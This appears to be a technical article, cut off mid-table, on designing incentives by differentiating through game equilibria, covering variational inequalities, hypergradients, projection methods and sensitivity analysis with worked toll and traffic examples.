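# Differentiating through game equilibria to design incentives, and where differentiability fails

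## What problem does the planner solve, and why does it want a gradient?

Incentive design is the problem of setting rules for self-interested people or firms so that their own choices also serve some wider aim. For example, a city charges drivers who enter its centre, a grid operator varies the price of electricity by the hour, and a firm ties a team's pay to its results. The party that sets the rules moves first. The others then adjust to the rules and to one another until none of them has reason to change. The economist Arthur Pigou studied this problem in 1920, in work on welfare economics, and the congested road has been a standard example since.

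If the planner can compute how the agents' settled behaviour shifts when a toll changes slightly, it can move the toll in the direction that helps, recompute and repeat. *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists gradient descent of this kind, dating from 1990, among the classical methods for such problems. Machine learning researchers have since revived the approach for much larger problems.

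### Games, equilibria and the two-level problem

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent that depends on what all of them do. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff when the others' actions stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no agent gains by changing only its own action. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the agents as a group, so a planner may want to intervene.

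The planner controls an incentive parameter, λ, which may be a single toll or a long list of numbers. (The literature also calls the planner a leader, principal or designer, and the agents followers.) Its problem is to

minimise L(λ, z*) over the allowed λ, where z* is a Nash equilibrium of the game under λ.

Here z* lists the actions of all the agents and L is the planner's loss. *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a road network. The planner sets tolls, drivers choose routes, and the loss is the total time on the road, which is the number of drivers on each stretch times the travel time there, summed over the network. The problem has two levels because the planner chooses only λ, and the agents' choices determine z*.

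When a game has several equilibria, the planner's loss depends on which one the agents reach, so the planner's problem must include an assumption about this. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) describes the two usual conventions. An optimistic planner assumes the response that suits it best, and a pessimistic planner assumes the one that suits it worst. The choice of convention can determine whether a best incentive exists. In one of Salas's examples, the planner picks a number x and wants |x| + y to be small, while a single agent picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The agent chooses 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and is indifferent when x is 0. The optimistic planner picks x = 0 and has a loss of 0. The pessimistic planner would have a loss of 1 there, so it prefers a slightly negative x, but it has no best choice because a negative x closer to 0 always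 gives a smaller loss.

The two-level structure comes from the economics of duopoly. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot described two firms that choose their outputs simultaneously and sell at a price that falls as total output rises. Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the timing in 1934, letting one firm commit to an output first, knowing how the other would react. Suppose the price, net of production costs, is 12 minus total output. Cournot's firms then produce 4 each and earn 16 each. Stackelberg's leader anticipates the follower's reaction and produces 6. The follower's best response is to produce 3, so the leader's profit rises to 18 and the follower's falls to 9.

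Two-level models resurfaced in the 1970s in work on defence, production and marketing, and transport researchers replaced the single follower with a population of drivers in equilibrium with one another. Researchers still cite the 1996 book by Zhi-Quan Luo, Jong-Shi Pang and Daniel Ralph, *Mathematical Programs with Equilibrium Constraints*, for the general form. A mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC) is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must form an equilibrium. Luo, Pang and Ralph wrote that condition as a variational inequality, a kind of inequality that covers many sorts of equilibrium.

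### A toll on a shared resource

A game small enough to solve by hand shows all the parts. Two agents draw on a shared resource, say a fishing ground. They use amounts x1 and x2, neither below 0, and each unit is worth 12 − x1 − x2 to whoever takes it, because the ground yields less the harder the two of them fish. The planner charges a toll of t per unit. The payoff of agent i is

x_i(12 − x1 − x2) − t·x_i.

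Hold x2 fixed and differentiate agent 1's payoff with respect to x1. The result is 12 − 2x1 − x2 − t, and the payoff peaks where this is zero. Agent 1's best response is therefore (12 − t − x2)/2, or 0 if that number is negative. Agent 2's best response has the same form with the labels swapped. In equilibrium both conditions hold together, and substituting one into the other gives

x1 = x2 = (12 − t)/3

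for any toll from 0 to 12. Apart from the toll this is Cournot's duopoly, and Salas's general solution for the duopoly has the same form.

The planner returns the toll revenue to the agents, who treat the refund as fixed when they decide how much to use. Tolls and refunds cancel out in the agents' combined payoff, so the planner wants to maximise the total value of the catch, Q(12 − Q), where Q = x1 + x2.

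| Toll t | Use per agent | Total use Q | Payoff per agent before refund | Toll revenue | Welfare Q(12 − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 20 |

Without a toll, the agents overfish. Each extra unit that agent 1 takes lowers the value of each of agent 2's units by 1, so agent 2 loses x2 in total, a loss agent 1 has no reason to consider. At the best outcome x2 is 3, so a toll of 3 per unit charges agent 1 exactly that amount. The same holds for agent 2. If each agent gets back half of the toll revenue, each ends up with 18 instead of 16.

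### The hypergradient

Few games have a formula like (12 − t)/3. Usually the planner has only the equilibrium at its current λ, which a computer has found numerically, and wants to know whether a small change in λ would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. That rate is the hypergradient: the total derivative of the planner's objective with respect to λ, with the agents' reaction included. For a single number λ the chain rule gives

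dL/dλ = ∂L/∂λ + Σ_i (∂L/∂z_i)·(dz_i*/dλ).

The direct term, ∂L/∂λ, is the effect of the incentive with every agent's action held fixed. The sum is the effect through the equilibrium. Each of its terms multiplies how much the planner's objective changes with an action by how much that action changes with the incentive. The derivative dz*/dλ is the equilibrium sensitivity. *BIG Hype* (Grontas, Belgioioso and colleagues, 2023) splits the hypergradient in the same way for games with one leader and many followers. When λ is a list, each entry has its own equation.

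In the fishing ground it is simpler to keep the sign positive and climb the welfare W = Q(12 − Q). The toll does not appear in W, since the planner returns the revenue, so the direct term is 0. One more unit of use by either agent changes W by 12 − 2Q, which at t = 0 is 12 − 16 = −4. From the formula for the equilibrium, each agent's use changes by −1/3 per unit of toll. With two agents,

dW/dt = 0 + 2·(−4)·(−1/3) = 8/3.

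The hypergradient is positive, so the planner should raise the toll. If the planner repeatedly moves t by half the current hypergradient, the toll goes from 0 to 1.33, 2.07 and 2.49. Welfare is then 35.88, close to the maximum of 36. At t = 3, the total Q is 6, so 12 − 2Q is 0 and the steps stop.

A planner that ignored the effect through the equilibrium would choose the wrong toll. The direct term is 0 at every toll, so the planner would see no reason to charge one. If it instead wanted to maximize revenue, t·Q, the direct term would be Q, which is positive as long as anyone fishes, so it would raise the toll until nobody did. At t = 3, the direct term for revenue is 6 and the effect through the equilibrium is 3·(−2/3) = −2, so the hypergradient is 4. The two terms cancel at t = 6, where revenue peaks at 24.

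A planner setting one toll hardly needs a gradient, because it can try twenty values and keep the best. Trial and error fails when λ contains many tolls, since ten candidate values for each of 1,000 tolls make 10^1000 combinations. Nudging the tolls one at a time to see how welfare changes takes 1,001 equilibrium computations for a single step. The chain rule gives the slope of welfare with respect to all 1,000 tolls at the one equilibrium the planner already has, provided the planner can compute that equilibrium's sensitivity to the tolls.

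In recent work, λ is often a long list. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a neural network that takes a description of a game and, in two of the paper's three applications, outputs altered payoffs. With two players and 16 actions each, the network already outputs 512 payoffs, and the planner's λ consists of all the network's weights. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) also uses a neural network, to set the rules of auctions with many bidders.

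The sensitivity is the hard part of the calculation. The other derivatives in the chain rule come from functions the planner wrote down itself, while z* results from the agents reacting to one another. Even with two agents, it is wrong to differentiate one agent's best response while holding the other's choice fixed. Agent 1's best response, (12 − t − x2)/2, falls by 1/2 per unit of toll if x2 stays fixed. But agent 2 also cuts back, which makes the ground more productive and offsets part of agent 1's reduction, so the net change is only −1/3. A planner that used −1/2 would compute a slope of 4 at t = 0 instead of 8/3.

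With thousands of agents, the planner has to work out thousands of such reactions at once. For 10,000 actions and 10,000 incentive entries, the full sensitivity is a table of 100 million numbers. In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues call calculating this table the main obstacle to any gradient method for these problems. The derivative also has to exist, which requires the agents to have a definite equilibrium near the current λ that changes smoothly with λ.

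### Worst-case hardness

Theorems about what any algorithm can do underlie the practical difficulty. On the agents' side, finding an equilibrium for a fixed λ is PPAD-complete for games with finitely many actions, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is an enormous collection of one-way paths, with a short program that computes the step before and the step after any point. The task is to find another end, given one end of a path. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

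Finding even an approximate equilibrium can be hard. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players leaves each of them able to gain up to about 0.31 by deviating. The paper's own theorem concerns games with more players. If the path problem takes close to exponential time, then for any fixed error below 1 there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm achieves that error. Two preprints from 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of a well-known related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Deng and colleagues note that the reported speed-ups are too small to directly contradict the version they use.

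The planner's problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast algorithm for it would settle the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) consider a planner who chooses one number between 0 and 1 and a single follower who solves a linear program, one of the simplest kinds of optimisation problem. Even then, deciding whether the planner can reach a given target is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, into the choice of that number. Each of the number's base-3 digits stands for a variable, the follower's optimal response extracts the digits, and the planner's best loss is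 −1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does. So a short λ doesn't make the problem easy if the response to it is complicated enough. Sugishita and Carvalho also show that with one planner variable, a local optimum, a point that no small change improves, can be found in polynomial time.

Part of the reason is combinatorial. Each agent in the fishing ground either fishes or stays out, and a different formula applies in each case, so twenty agents can split in 2^20 ways, a little over a million. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, traces the patchwork shape of these problems to such either-or conditions. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that even two-level problems built entirely from smooth functions can be as hard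 as minimising a very general class of functions, including functions with jumps. They conclude that some regularity of the lower level must be assumed.

These results describe the worst case, and the fishing ground is far from it. Every gradient method for incentive design relies on assumptions that exclude the bad cases to keep the problem tractable, and most also look only for a local optimum. Grontas and colleagues assume strong monotonicity, a condition on the agents' costs that guarantees exactly one equilibrium for each λ. Thoma and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator may recommend actions to the players, and a looser variant of it. These equilibria form a convex set, from which one can select a unique member. Corecco and colleagues replace a large population of interchangeable agents with an infinite one. The bound on the resulting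 error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents cut the bound to a tenth. Such assumptions rule out some problems altogether. Li and colleagues' 2023 method, which also assumes strong monotonicity, excludes planners whose follower solves a linear program, the case in which one number was enough to make the problem NP-complete.

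## How is an equilibrium rewritten as an equation?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium compares each agent's action with every alternative, and a list of comparisons has no derivative. In the fishing ground, the comparisons reduced to two equations because each agent's payoff peaks where its slope is zero. This shortcut fails when an agent's best action is at the edge of its options. At a toll of 13, for example, neither agent fishes, and the slope of each agent's payoff there is −1, not zero. A variational inequality (VI) covers both cases, and a geometric operation called projection turns it into an equation.

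### From slopes to a single inequality

A game is roughly a set of coupled optimisation problems (Scutari, Palomar and colleagues, 2010, *Convex optimization, game theory, and variational inequality theory*), so the derivation starts with one agent's problem. Much of the literature works with costs, so f_i denotes agent i's cost, which is its payoff with the sign reversed. In the fishing ground example, the derivative of agent 1's cost with respect to its own use is 2x1 + x2 − 12 + t.

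Hold the other agents' actions fixed, and let agent i choose x_i from a set Z_i. Suppose this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If x_i* minimises the agent's cost, a small move from x_i* towards any other allowed action can't lower that cost. In symbols,

∇_i f_i(z*)·(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0 for every x_i in Z_i.

Here ∇_i is the derivative with respect to agent i's own action, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Where the agent can move in every direction, only a derivative of zero satisfies this condition, but at the edge of the allowed actions the derivative can be nonzero. For example, with a toll of 13, each agent's derivative at zero use is 1, and the condition holds because 1·(x_i − 0) is at least 0 for every use x_i the agent may choose.

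Now stack the agents' derivatives into one long vector,

F(z) = (∇_1 f_1(z), …, ∇_n f_n(z)).

Mathematicians call F the pseudo-gradient, since its entries come from different agents' costs, whereas a true gradient comes from a single function. Adding up the agents' conditions gives the variational inequality:

F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in Z,

where Z contains every combination of allowed actions. The sum loses no information. To recover agent i's own condition, choose a z that differs from z* only in agent i's action.

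That last step works only if each agent's options don't depend on what the others do. Suppose a law caps the agents' total use at 6 and there is no toll. Every split of the 6 units is stable, because neither agent may take more and neither wants less. But the VI over all permitted pairs has only one solution, (3, 3). At the split (2, 4), F is (−4, −2), and moving one unit from agent 2 to agent 1 gives −4 + 2 = −2, which violates the inequality. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, already allowed for constraints that depend on everyone's actions and proved that an equilibrium exists. Grontas and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the planner give each agent its own cap, with the caps adding up to the total.

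### When a solution is an equilibrium

*Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) gives precise conditions under which the Nash equilibria and the solutions of the VI are the same points. Each agent's action set must be nonempty, closed (it includes its edges) and convex. Each agent's cost must be convex and continuously differentiable in that agent's own action, whatever the others do. The paper takes this result from Francisco Facchinei and Jong-Shi Pang's 2003 book *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems*, the standard reference.

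Convexity is what makes a condition on small moves sufficient for large ones. A convex cost lies on or above its tangent at x_i*, so the cost of any other action x_i is at least

f_i(x_i*) + ∇_i f_i(z*)·(x_i − x_i*),

and the VI ensures that the second term isn't negative. The cost needs to be convex only in the agent's own action, and can have any shape in the actions of others.

Without convexity, a solution of the VI may be only a stationary point, where no small move helps to first order. Suppose a single agent chooses x between 0 and 3 at a cost of 2x − x², so that production gets cheaper with scale. The derivative is 2 − 2x, and the VI has three solutions. At x = 0 the derivative is 2, and the agent can only move up, which raises the cost at first. At x = 1 the derivative is zero, but the cost is 1, the highest in the range. The third solution is x = 3, which the agent chooses because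 the cost there is −3, the lowest in the range. A planner whose algorithm stopped at 0 would compute the sensitivity of a choice the agent would not make.

With two agents, it is possible that no solution of the VI is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each agent chooses a position between −1 and 1. Agent 1 wants to minimize the squared distance between them, and agent 2 wants to maximize it. No pair of positions is a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would move if the positions differed and agent 2 would move if they coincided. Yet F is zero whenever the positions coincide, so the VI has infinitely many solutions.

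Shanbhag (2023), in *Games and Equilibria under Uncertainty*, extends the equivalence to convex costs with kinks, where the derivative doesn't exist, by letting F take a whole range of slopes at each kink. This approach doesn't work for a cost that jumps, because there is no slope at the jump for F to take.

### The projection equation

The projection P(y) of a point y is the point of Z nearest to it. In the fishing ground Z contains the pairs with no negative entry, so projecting means replacing negative numbers with 0. For any r > 0, a point z* solves the VI if and only if

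z* = P(z* − rF(z*)).

The proof applies the single-agent condition to the projection itself. The point p = P(y) minimises half the squared distance to y, a convex function of p whose gradient is p − y. So p is the projection of y exactly when

(p − y)·(z − p) ≥ 0 for every z in Z.

If y = z* − rF(z*) and p = z*, then p − y = rF(z*), and the condition becomes rF(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0. Dividing by r gives the VI, and each step is reversible.

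Both sides of the equation are functions of z* and the incentive, so the planner can differentiate it wherever the projection has a derivative. The equation can also be used as an algorithm, called the projection method, which starts from any z, computes P(z − rF(z)), and repeats with the result. At each step, each agent shifts its action in the direction that lowers its own cost, and the projection moves any action that has left the allowed set back into it.

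### Multipliers instead of projection

Action sets usually come as a list of constraints, such as a budget, a capacity or a ban on negative quantities. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions attach a number called a multiplier to each constraint. In the fishing ground, where the only constraint on agent i is x_i ≥ 0, they are

2x_i + x_j − 12 + t − m_i = 0, with x_i ≥ 0, m_i ≥ 0 and x_i·m_i = 0.

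Because the product of x_i and m_i is zero, at least one of them must be zero. An agent that fishes has m_i = 0, which leaves the familiar equation for the slope. An agent that stays out has x_i = 0, and m_i is the amount by which the toll would have to fall before fishing became profitable. At a toll of 13, both multipliers are 1. For general constraints g_k(x_i) ≤ 0, the agent's derivative plus the sum of the terms m_k·∇g_k(x_i) must be zero, and so must each product m_k·g_k(x_i). For convex constraints, these conditions are equivalent to the VI if all the constraints are linear or if some action satisfies them all strictly, with g_k(x_i) < 0 for every k.

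The projection form is more convenient when the projection is easy to compute, as it is with simple upper and lower bounds, because it adds no unknowns. With many interlocking constraints, each projection requires solving an optimisation problem. Li and colleagues (2020) convert it into a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The KKT form lists every constraint separately, so the multipliers show which ones bind. It also lets the planner pass the whole two-level problem to a general-purpose solver, with the agents' conditions as extra constraints.

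The either-or products are difficult for such solvers. Grontas and colleagues describe two common workarounds. One relaxes the equilibrium conditions, for example by requiring x_i·m_i to be at most a small number, and then shrinks that number towards zero. The computation tends to become unstable as the number gets close to zero. The other adds a 0-or-1 variable for each either-or choice, which is practical only for small problems.

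### Monotonicity, uniqueness and convergence

The projection equation implies that an equilibrium exists when the action sets are bounded. The map from z to P(z − rF(z)) is continuous and sends Z into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem every such map on a closed, bounded and convex set has a fixed point. The lecture notes *Fixed Points and VIs* apply this argument to traffic.

Uniqueness depends on how F changes from one point to another. For all pairs of different points y and z in Z, F is

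- monotone if (F(y) − F(z))·(y − z) ≥ 0
- strictly monotone if (F(y) − F(z))·(y − z) > 0
- strongly monotone if (F(y) − F(z))·(y − z) ≥ μ|y − z|² for one fixed μ > 0.

With a single agent, F is the slope of its cost, and F is monotone if that slope never falls. Scutari and colleagues list the consequences of monotonicity in their 2012 paper. If F is monotone, the equilibria form a convex set, which may be empty when actions are unbounded. Strict monotonicity allows at most one equilibrium, and strong monotonicity guarantees exactly one, even with unbounded actions. To see why strict monotonicity allows at most one, suppose two different points y and z both solve the VI. Then F(y)·(z − y) ≥ 0 and F(z)·(y − z) ≥ 0, and adding the two gives (F(y) − F(z))·(y − z) ≤ 0, which strict monotonicity rules out.

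For smooth F, we can check strong monotonicity using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F's entries. If the average of the Jacobian and its transpose has no eigenvalue below μ anywhere, F is strongly monotone with that μ. In the fishing ground, F_i = 2x_i + x_j − 12 + t, so the Jacobian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which is already symmetric. Its eigenvalues are 1, for shifts of use from one agent to the other, and 3, for equal increases by both. So μ is 1, and every toll leads to exactly one equilibrium.

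A game can have several equilibria even if each agent's cost is strictly convex in its own action. For example, if the value of a unit to agent i is 12 − x_i − 3x_j instead of 12 − x_i − x_j, the other agent's use lowers that value more than agent i's own use does. Without a toll, this game has equilibria at (2.4, 2.4), (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the Jacobian has eigenvalues 5 and −1. Rosen proved uniqueness for what he called strictly concave games, which must satisfy a condition on all the agents together. F must be strictly monotone after each agent's entry is multiplied by some fixed positive weight. These weights don't change the equilibria, because an agent makes the same choices when its cost is multiplied by a positive constant.

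They also widen the class of games. In an example from Scutari and colleagues, F = (x1 + 4x2, x2 − x1/8) isn't monotone, although the game has only one equilibrium. Multiplying agent 2's entry by 32 makes the cross effects 4 and −4. These cancel in the averaged Jacobian, leaving 1 and 32 on the diagonal, so the weighted F is strongly monotone. Scutari and colleagues instead prove uniqueness by showing that the cross effects are weak compared with each agent's effect on its own slope.

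Strong monotonicity also makes the projection method converge, provided F has a limited rate of change: |F(y) − F(z)| ≤ K|y − z| for some constant K. Projecting two points never moves them further apart, so one step from z to z′ satisfies

|z′ − z*|² ≤ (1 − 2rμ + r²K²)|z − z*|².

The factor is below 1 for any positive r smaller than 2μ/K², the condition Sakos (2025) gives in *Learning with Variational Inequalities*. In the fishing ground, K is 3, so the condition guarantees convergence for r below 2/9.

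That bound is stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues quote a sharper test from the transport researcher Stella Dafermos. For the fishing ground, it requires |1 − r| and |1 − 3r| to be below 1, so any r below 2/3 works. The best choice is r = 1/2, where both numbers are 1/2. The table shows the method at a toll of 3 with r = 1/2, starting with agent 1 taking 12 units and agent 2 taking nothing.

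| Step | x1 | x2 | F1 | F2 | z − F/2, before projection | Distance to (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 3 | (4.5, −1.5) | 9.49 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | (4.5, 2.25) | 3.35 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | (3.38, 2.25) | 1.68 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.25 | 0 | −1.13 | (3.38, 2.81) | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 2.81 | 0.56 | 0 | (3.09, 2.81) | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 0 | −0.28 | (3.09, 2.95) | 0.21 |

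In the first step, the projection replaces −1.5 with 0. After that, the distance to the equilibrium halves with each step. With r = 1, the method fails. Starting from (0, 0), it alternates between (9, 9) and (0, 0) forever.

In this game, a step with r = 1/2 is the same as both agents switching to their best responses at once. Shanbhag derives the Jacobian for any number of Cournot firms, and with n agents in the fishing ground its eigenvalues are 1 and n + 1. A step of 1/2 multiplies a deviation shared by all the agents by (1 − n)/2, which is −1 for three agents and −1.5 for four, so simultaneous best responses converge for two agents but not for three or more. The projection method still converges with a smaller r, but slowly. For 100 agents, the best r is 1/51, and each step removes only about 2% of the error.

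If F is merely monotone, there may be no step size that works. For example, if agent 1 chooses x to minimise xy and agent 2 chooses y to maximise it, then F = (y, −x) and the equilibrium is (0, 0). Each step of size r multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + r² until the agents reach the limits of their actions. Strict monotonicity and a small r are not enough either, although Li and colleagues write that they are. Adding x³ and y³ to the two entries of F makes it strictly monotone, but close to (0, 0) the steps still lead away from it.

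Sakos describes a fix, the extragradient method. It takes a trial step, computes F at the trial point, and uses that value to step from the original point. In the xy game with r = 1/2, an ordinary step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the equilibrium, while an extragradient step leads to (0.75, 0.5), which is 0.90 away. For monotone F and bounded actions, the average of the trial points approaches an equilibrium, with an error bound inversely proportional to the number of steps.

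### Traffic as a variational inequality

Much of this theory developed in the study of traffic. *Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Nagurney, 2014) describes Pigou's example of two roads between the same two places. In 1952 John Wardrop stated the condition that now defines a traffic equilibrium: all the routes that drivers use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster.

Let x list the number of drivers on each road and c(x) the travel times. A Wardrop equilibrium x* is a flow for which

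c(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow x.

Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect travel times, so the times themselves take the place of F. The product c(x*)·x is the total time drivers would spend under another flow x if travel times stayed at their values under x*, and the inequality means that no rerouting lowers this total. If a route in use were slower than an alternative, moving its drivers to the alternative would lower the total.

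Suppose 10,000 drivers choose between roads A and B, with a and b thousand drivers on each. Road A takes 5 + 2a + b minutes and road B takes 19 + b, because traffic from A has to give way to traffic from B where the roads meet. In equilibrium, a = 7 and b = 3, and both roads take 22 minutes. At a = 8 and b = 2, the roads take 23 and 21 minutes, and moving a thousand drivers to B gives −23 + 21 = −2, so that split isn't an equilibrium. A toll on A that drivers value at 2 minutes adds 2 to A's entry in c. The equilibrium becomes a = 6 and b = 4, and total driving time falls from 220,000 to 218,000 minutes.

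The delays in this example are lopsided, since drivers on B slow those on A but not the reverse. When cross effects are equal, the Jacobian is symmetric, and Shanbhag shows that F is then the gradient of a single function. In the fishing ground that function is

h = x1² + x1·x2 + x2² − (12 − t)(x1 + x2),

and minimising h gives the equilibrium without any need for a VI. (It differs from the planner's objective: with no toll, h is lowest at a total use of 8 and welfare is highest at 6.) With two roads and a fixed number of drivers, such a function exists even for lopsided delays, because one number describes the split. In larger networks it generally doesn't. According to *Network Economics*, work by Smith in 1979 and Dafermos in 1980 extended the theory to these cases and made VIs a primary tool for analysing traffic. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*,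 had two-way streets, intersections and different kinds of vehicle on the same road in mind. She used the VI to prove that an equilibrium exists, to design an algorithm that finds it, and to estimate how fast the algorithm converges.

When travel times in a road network are strongly monotone, the equilibrium traffic on each road is unique, but the number of drivers on each route may not be. Suppose every trip takes one of two roads to a bridge and then one of two roads beyond it. The four roads make four routes, and many different ways of dividing drivers among those routes put the same traffic on every road. Because the traffic on each road is unique, a planner can differentiate it even when the number of drivers on each route is not.

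## How is the derivative of an equilibrium computed?

An equilibrium is a point that one step of the projection method leaves unchanged. Let h(z, λ) now stand for that step, P(z − rF(z, λ)), where the incentive λ enters through the agents' costs. Then

z* = h(z*, λ).

The planner can get dz*/dλ from this equation in two ways. Implicit differentiation differentiates the equation once, at the equilibrium. Unrolled differentiation differentiates every step the computer took to reach the equilibrium and combines the results. In the fishing ground, both methods should give −1/3, the change in each agent's use per unit of toll.

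### Implicit differentiation

If λ changes slightly, the two sides of the equation must change by the same amount. The right-hand side changes because λ appears in it and also because z* moves. Let A be the matrix ∂h/∂z and B the matrix ∂h/∂λ, both taken at the equilibrium. Then

dz*/dλ = A·dz*/dλ + B,

and solving for the sensitivity gives

dz*/dλ = (I − A)^(−1)·B,

where I is the identity matrix. The implicit function theorem justifies this when h has continuous derivatives near the equilibrium and I − A has an inverse. For each λ close to the current one, the equation then has exactly one solution near z*, and that solution varies smoothly with λ.

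Take the fishing ground with r = 1/2 and a toll below 12. Both agents fish, so the projection changes nothing near the equilibrium, and the first entry of h is (12 − t − x2)/2, agent 1's best response. Its derivatives are 0 with respect to x1, −1/2 with respect to x2 and −1/2 with respect to t. The second entry has the same form, so

A = [[0, −1/2], [−1/2, 0]] and B = (−1/2, −1/2).

Both entries of B are −1/2, the wrong answer from earlier, which is the reduction each agent would make if the other did not adjust. Multiplying B by the inverse of I − A, which is [[4/3, −2/3], [−2/3, 4/3]], accounts for the agents' reactions to each other and gives the same result for each agent: 4/3·(−1/2) − 2/3·(−1/2) = −1/3.

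The step size r does not affect the derivative. When no constraint binds, A = I − rJ and B = −r·∂F/∂λ, where J is the Jacobian of F. The two factors of r cancel, so the derivative is −J^(−1)·∂F/∂λ. Strong monotonicity guarantees that J has an inverse.

### The derivative of a projection

When constraints bind, A and B also contain the derivative of the projection. In the fishing ground, this derivative is 1 for an agent that fishes and 0 for one that stays out. At a toll of 13 every agent stays out, so A and B are zero. The sensitivity is therefore also zero, which means a slightly lower toll brings nobody back.

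For other action sets the planner needs a general method. The projection of y is the z that minimises ½|z − y|² under the constraints, which is a quadratic program when the constraints are linear. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built neural networks in which some layers output the solution of a quadratic program, and they obtained the derivative by differentiating the KKT conditions. For constraints G_k·z ≤ g_k with multipliers m_k, the differentiated conditions are

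dz + Σ_k G_k·dm_k = dy, and
m_k(G_k·dz) + (G_k·z − g_k)·dm_k = 0 for every k.

These equations are linear in dz and dm. If constraint k is slack, its multiplier is zero, the second equation gives dm_k = 0, and the constraint has no effect on dz. If it binds with a positive multiplier, the second equation becomes G_k·dz = 0, so the projected point can move only along the constraint. If it binds with a multiplier of zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 0, the system has no unique solution, and the projection has a kink. In the fishing ground this happens at a toll of exactly 12, where the agents are about to stop fishing.

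### When the derivative exists

Mathematicians worked out general conditions for VIs in the 1980s, building on results of 1976 by Anthony Fiacco for ordinary optimisation problems. According to Qiu and Magnanti (1987), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Variational Inequalities*, Roger Tobin carried Fiacco's results over to VIs in 1986 under three conditions:

- strict complementarity, meaning that every binding constraint has a positive multiplier
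- linear independence of the binding constraints' gradients, which makes the multipliers unique
- a second-order condition, which for linear constraints requires J to be positive definite for the small moves that the binding constraints allow.

Together, these conditions make the equilibrium a smooth function of λ near λ's current value. Qiu and Magnanti also describe a 1985 result by Jerzy Kyparisis, who dropped strict complementarity and strengthened the second-order condition. The equilibrium then still has a derivative in each direction, but raising a toll slightly may not have the opposite effect of lowering it slightly. Dafermos returned to the question in *Sensitivity Analysis in Variational Inequalities* (1988), using a geometric argument to derive conditions for local uniqueness, continuity and differentiability.

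Traffic networks often violate these conditions because the number of drivers on each route may not be unique. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Equilibrium Network Flow*, Tobin and Friesz (1988) select one set of route flows, restrict the problem so that this set is the only solution, and differentiate the restricted problem. The derivatives of the traffic on each road are the same as in the original problem.

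Their formula was still the most widely used one in transport research in 2004, according to *On the applicability of sensitivity analysis formulas for traffic equilibrium models* (Josefsson and Patriksson, 2004). The paper shows that the formula can fail even when the derivative exists. One of its examples has the same layout as the bridge network, with two roads before the bridge and two after it. Two units of traffic cross, and the travel time on each road equals the traffic on it, so every road carries 1 unit. If the first road becomes slower by a small amount, half that amount of traffic moves to its alternative, so the derivative of the first road's traffic with respect to the added delay is −1/2. But the formula needs a set of route flows in which exactly three of the four routes carry traffic. If one route carries α, the others must carry 1 − α, 1 − α and α, so only two or four routes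 can be in use, and the formula cannot be applied.

In this network, the failure occurs only when the split is exactly even at both stages. Josefsson and Patriksson avoid this failure by solving a second, linearised traffic equilibrium whose unknowns are the changes in traffic. This needs no large matrices, and existing traffic software can do it with small modifications. Qiu and Magnanti's earlier paper, *Sensitivity Analysis for Variational Inequalities Defined on Polyhedral Sets* (1989), also covers equilibria that aren't unique, by extending the idea of a derivative to sets of solutions.

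### Unrolled differentiation

The projection method computes z^1, z^2 and so on from a starting point z^0 by the rule z^(k+1) = h(z^k, λ). Differentiating the rule gives a second recursion, which runs alongside the first:

dz^(k+1)/dλ = A_k·dz^k/dλ + B_k,

where A_k and B_k are the derivatives of h at z^k. It starts from zero because the starting point doesn't depend on λ. The table adds these derivatives to the earlier run of the projection method, with a toll of 3 and r = 1/2.

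| Step | x1 | x2 | dx1/dt | dx2/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
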